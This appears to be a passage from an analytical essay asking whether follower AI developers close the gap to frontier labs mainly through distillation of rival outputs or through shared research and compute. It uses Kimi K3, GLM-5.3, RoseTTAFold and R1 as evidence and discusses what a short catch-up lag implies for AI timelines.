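The most useful comparison is between capabilities whose outputs followers can and can't collect. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with hacking, so distillation should help least with that skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 fits this pattern, with strong general scores but weak results on building attacks.

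GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks within five months, although few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so distillation probably does not explain its progress. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, which could explain the result. K3's weakness at hacking may therefore only mean that Moonshot did not train for it. Together, the two cases suggest that developers can catch up quickly without distillation, at least once another developer has shown that a capability is possible.

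AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is another test case. Academics built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, when they knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. They had no service from which to collect millions of outputs, so distillation can't explain their speed. Knowing the outline and that it worked was enough to get them most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, with RoseTTAFold scoring about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

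If followers mainly use the same public research and better chips as the leaders, their progress should be steady and depend little on what the leaders release. K3's unofficial score is consistent with this because it falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. But steady distillation could produce the same trend, so the trend line alone can't show which explanation is right. If shared research and chips are the main cause, followers should also sometimes reach a new capability first. Ho's examples are evidence against this, since OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

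thezvi cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about 8 months behind, while its later training was closer to the frontier. Distillation and cheap new methods such as GRPO mostly improve the later stages, so a much longer lag in pretraining would suggest that they partly explain how quickly open models catch up. R1's weak factual recall fits this too.

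Three more comparisons would be informative, but they need data that companies hold:

- A developer could train the same base model twice with equal compute, once with a rival's outputs and once without, and compare the results on private benchmarks.
- Closed developers could check whether a follower's lag grew after they blocked its accounts.
- Researchers could compare followers that hired staff from the leading company with followers that did not, to measure how much methods spread through people.

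According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued in a memo that developers who rely on distillation should have little confidence in their models' reliability. If he is right, scores should drop more for heavy distillers' models than for others between public and private tests. Open-weight models as a group do worse on private tests, but nobody has compared heavy and light distillers.

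### What a short lag implies for AI timelines

The short lag does not show that AI will advance quickly in general, because it starts only once the first developer has deployed a new idea. Arguments for slow progress usually concern the time before that, when developers have to find the idea, test it against many that fail, and build a system large enough to make it useful.

It took several times as long to deploy the first reasoning model as to copy it. The research on chains of thought that DeepSeek builds on dates from 2022, 20 to 32 months before OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model 4.3 months after o1-preview. It is debatable when the idea behind reasoning models began, and counting from PPO in 2017 puts the first deployment about seven years after the idea.

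A short average lag can result from slow progress by closed developers. In a hypothetical case, closed developers make one breakthrough every five years, and open-weight developers match each one after four months. Under a lenient rule, the lag grows from zero to four months after each breakthrough and then returns to zero, so it averages about 4 days over the five years. If breakthroughs come every six months instead, the average is about 40 days, ten times as long, although open-weight developers still catch up in four months. Something similar happened in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B nearly closed the gap after closed models had improved slowly for a year following GPT-4.

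The lag could also grow as AI speeds up AI research. Ho expects this speedup to increase, and frontier companies can run more copies of better models than their competitors can. The capability gap could therefore widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Estimates of how quickly catching up gets cheaper also don't measure how fast anyone reaches new scores. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, participants debate how fast the cost of reaching an already demonstrated score falls. One analysis gives a 16- to 26-fold drop per year for some score ranges. One participant thinks this overstates algorithmic progress, but that the common estimate of threefold is too low.

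The lag does bear on the narrower argument that turning a known idea into a working system takes years. R1 is evidence against this when the method takes little compute and the follower already has a strong base model. GPT-3 suggests the argument holds when compute is the main obstacle, since comparable open models took about two years to appear after OpenAI described its method in 2020.
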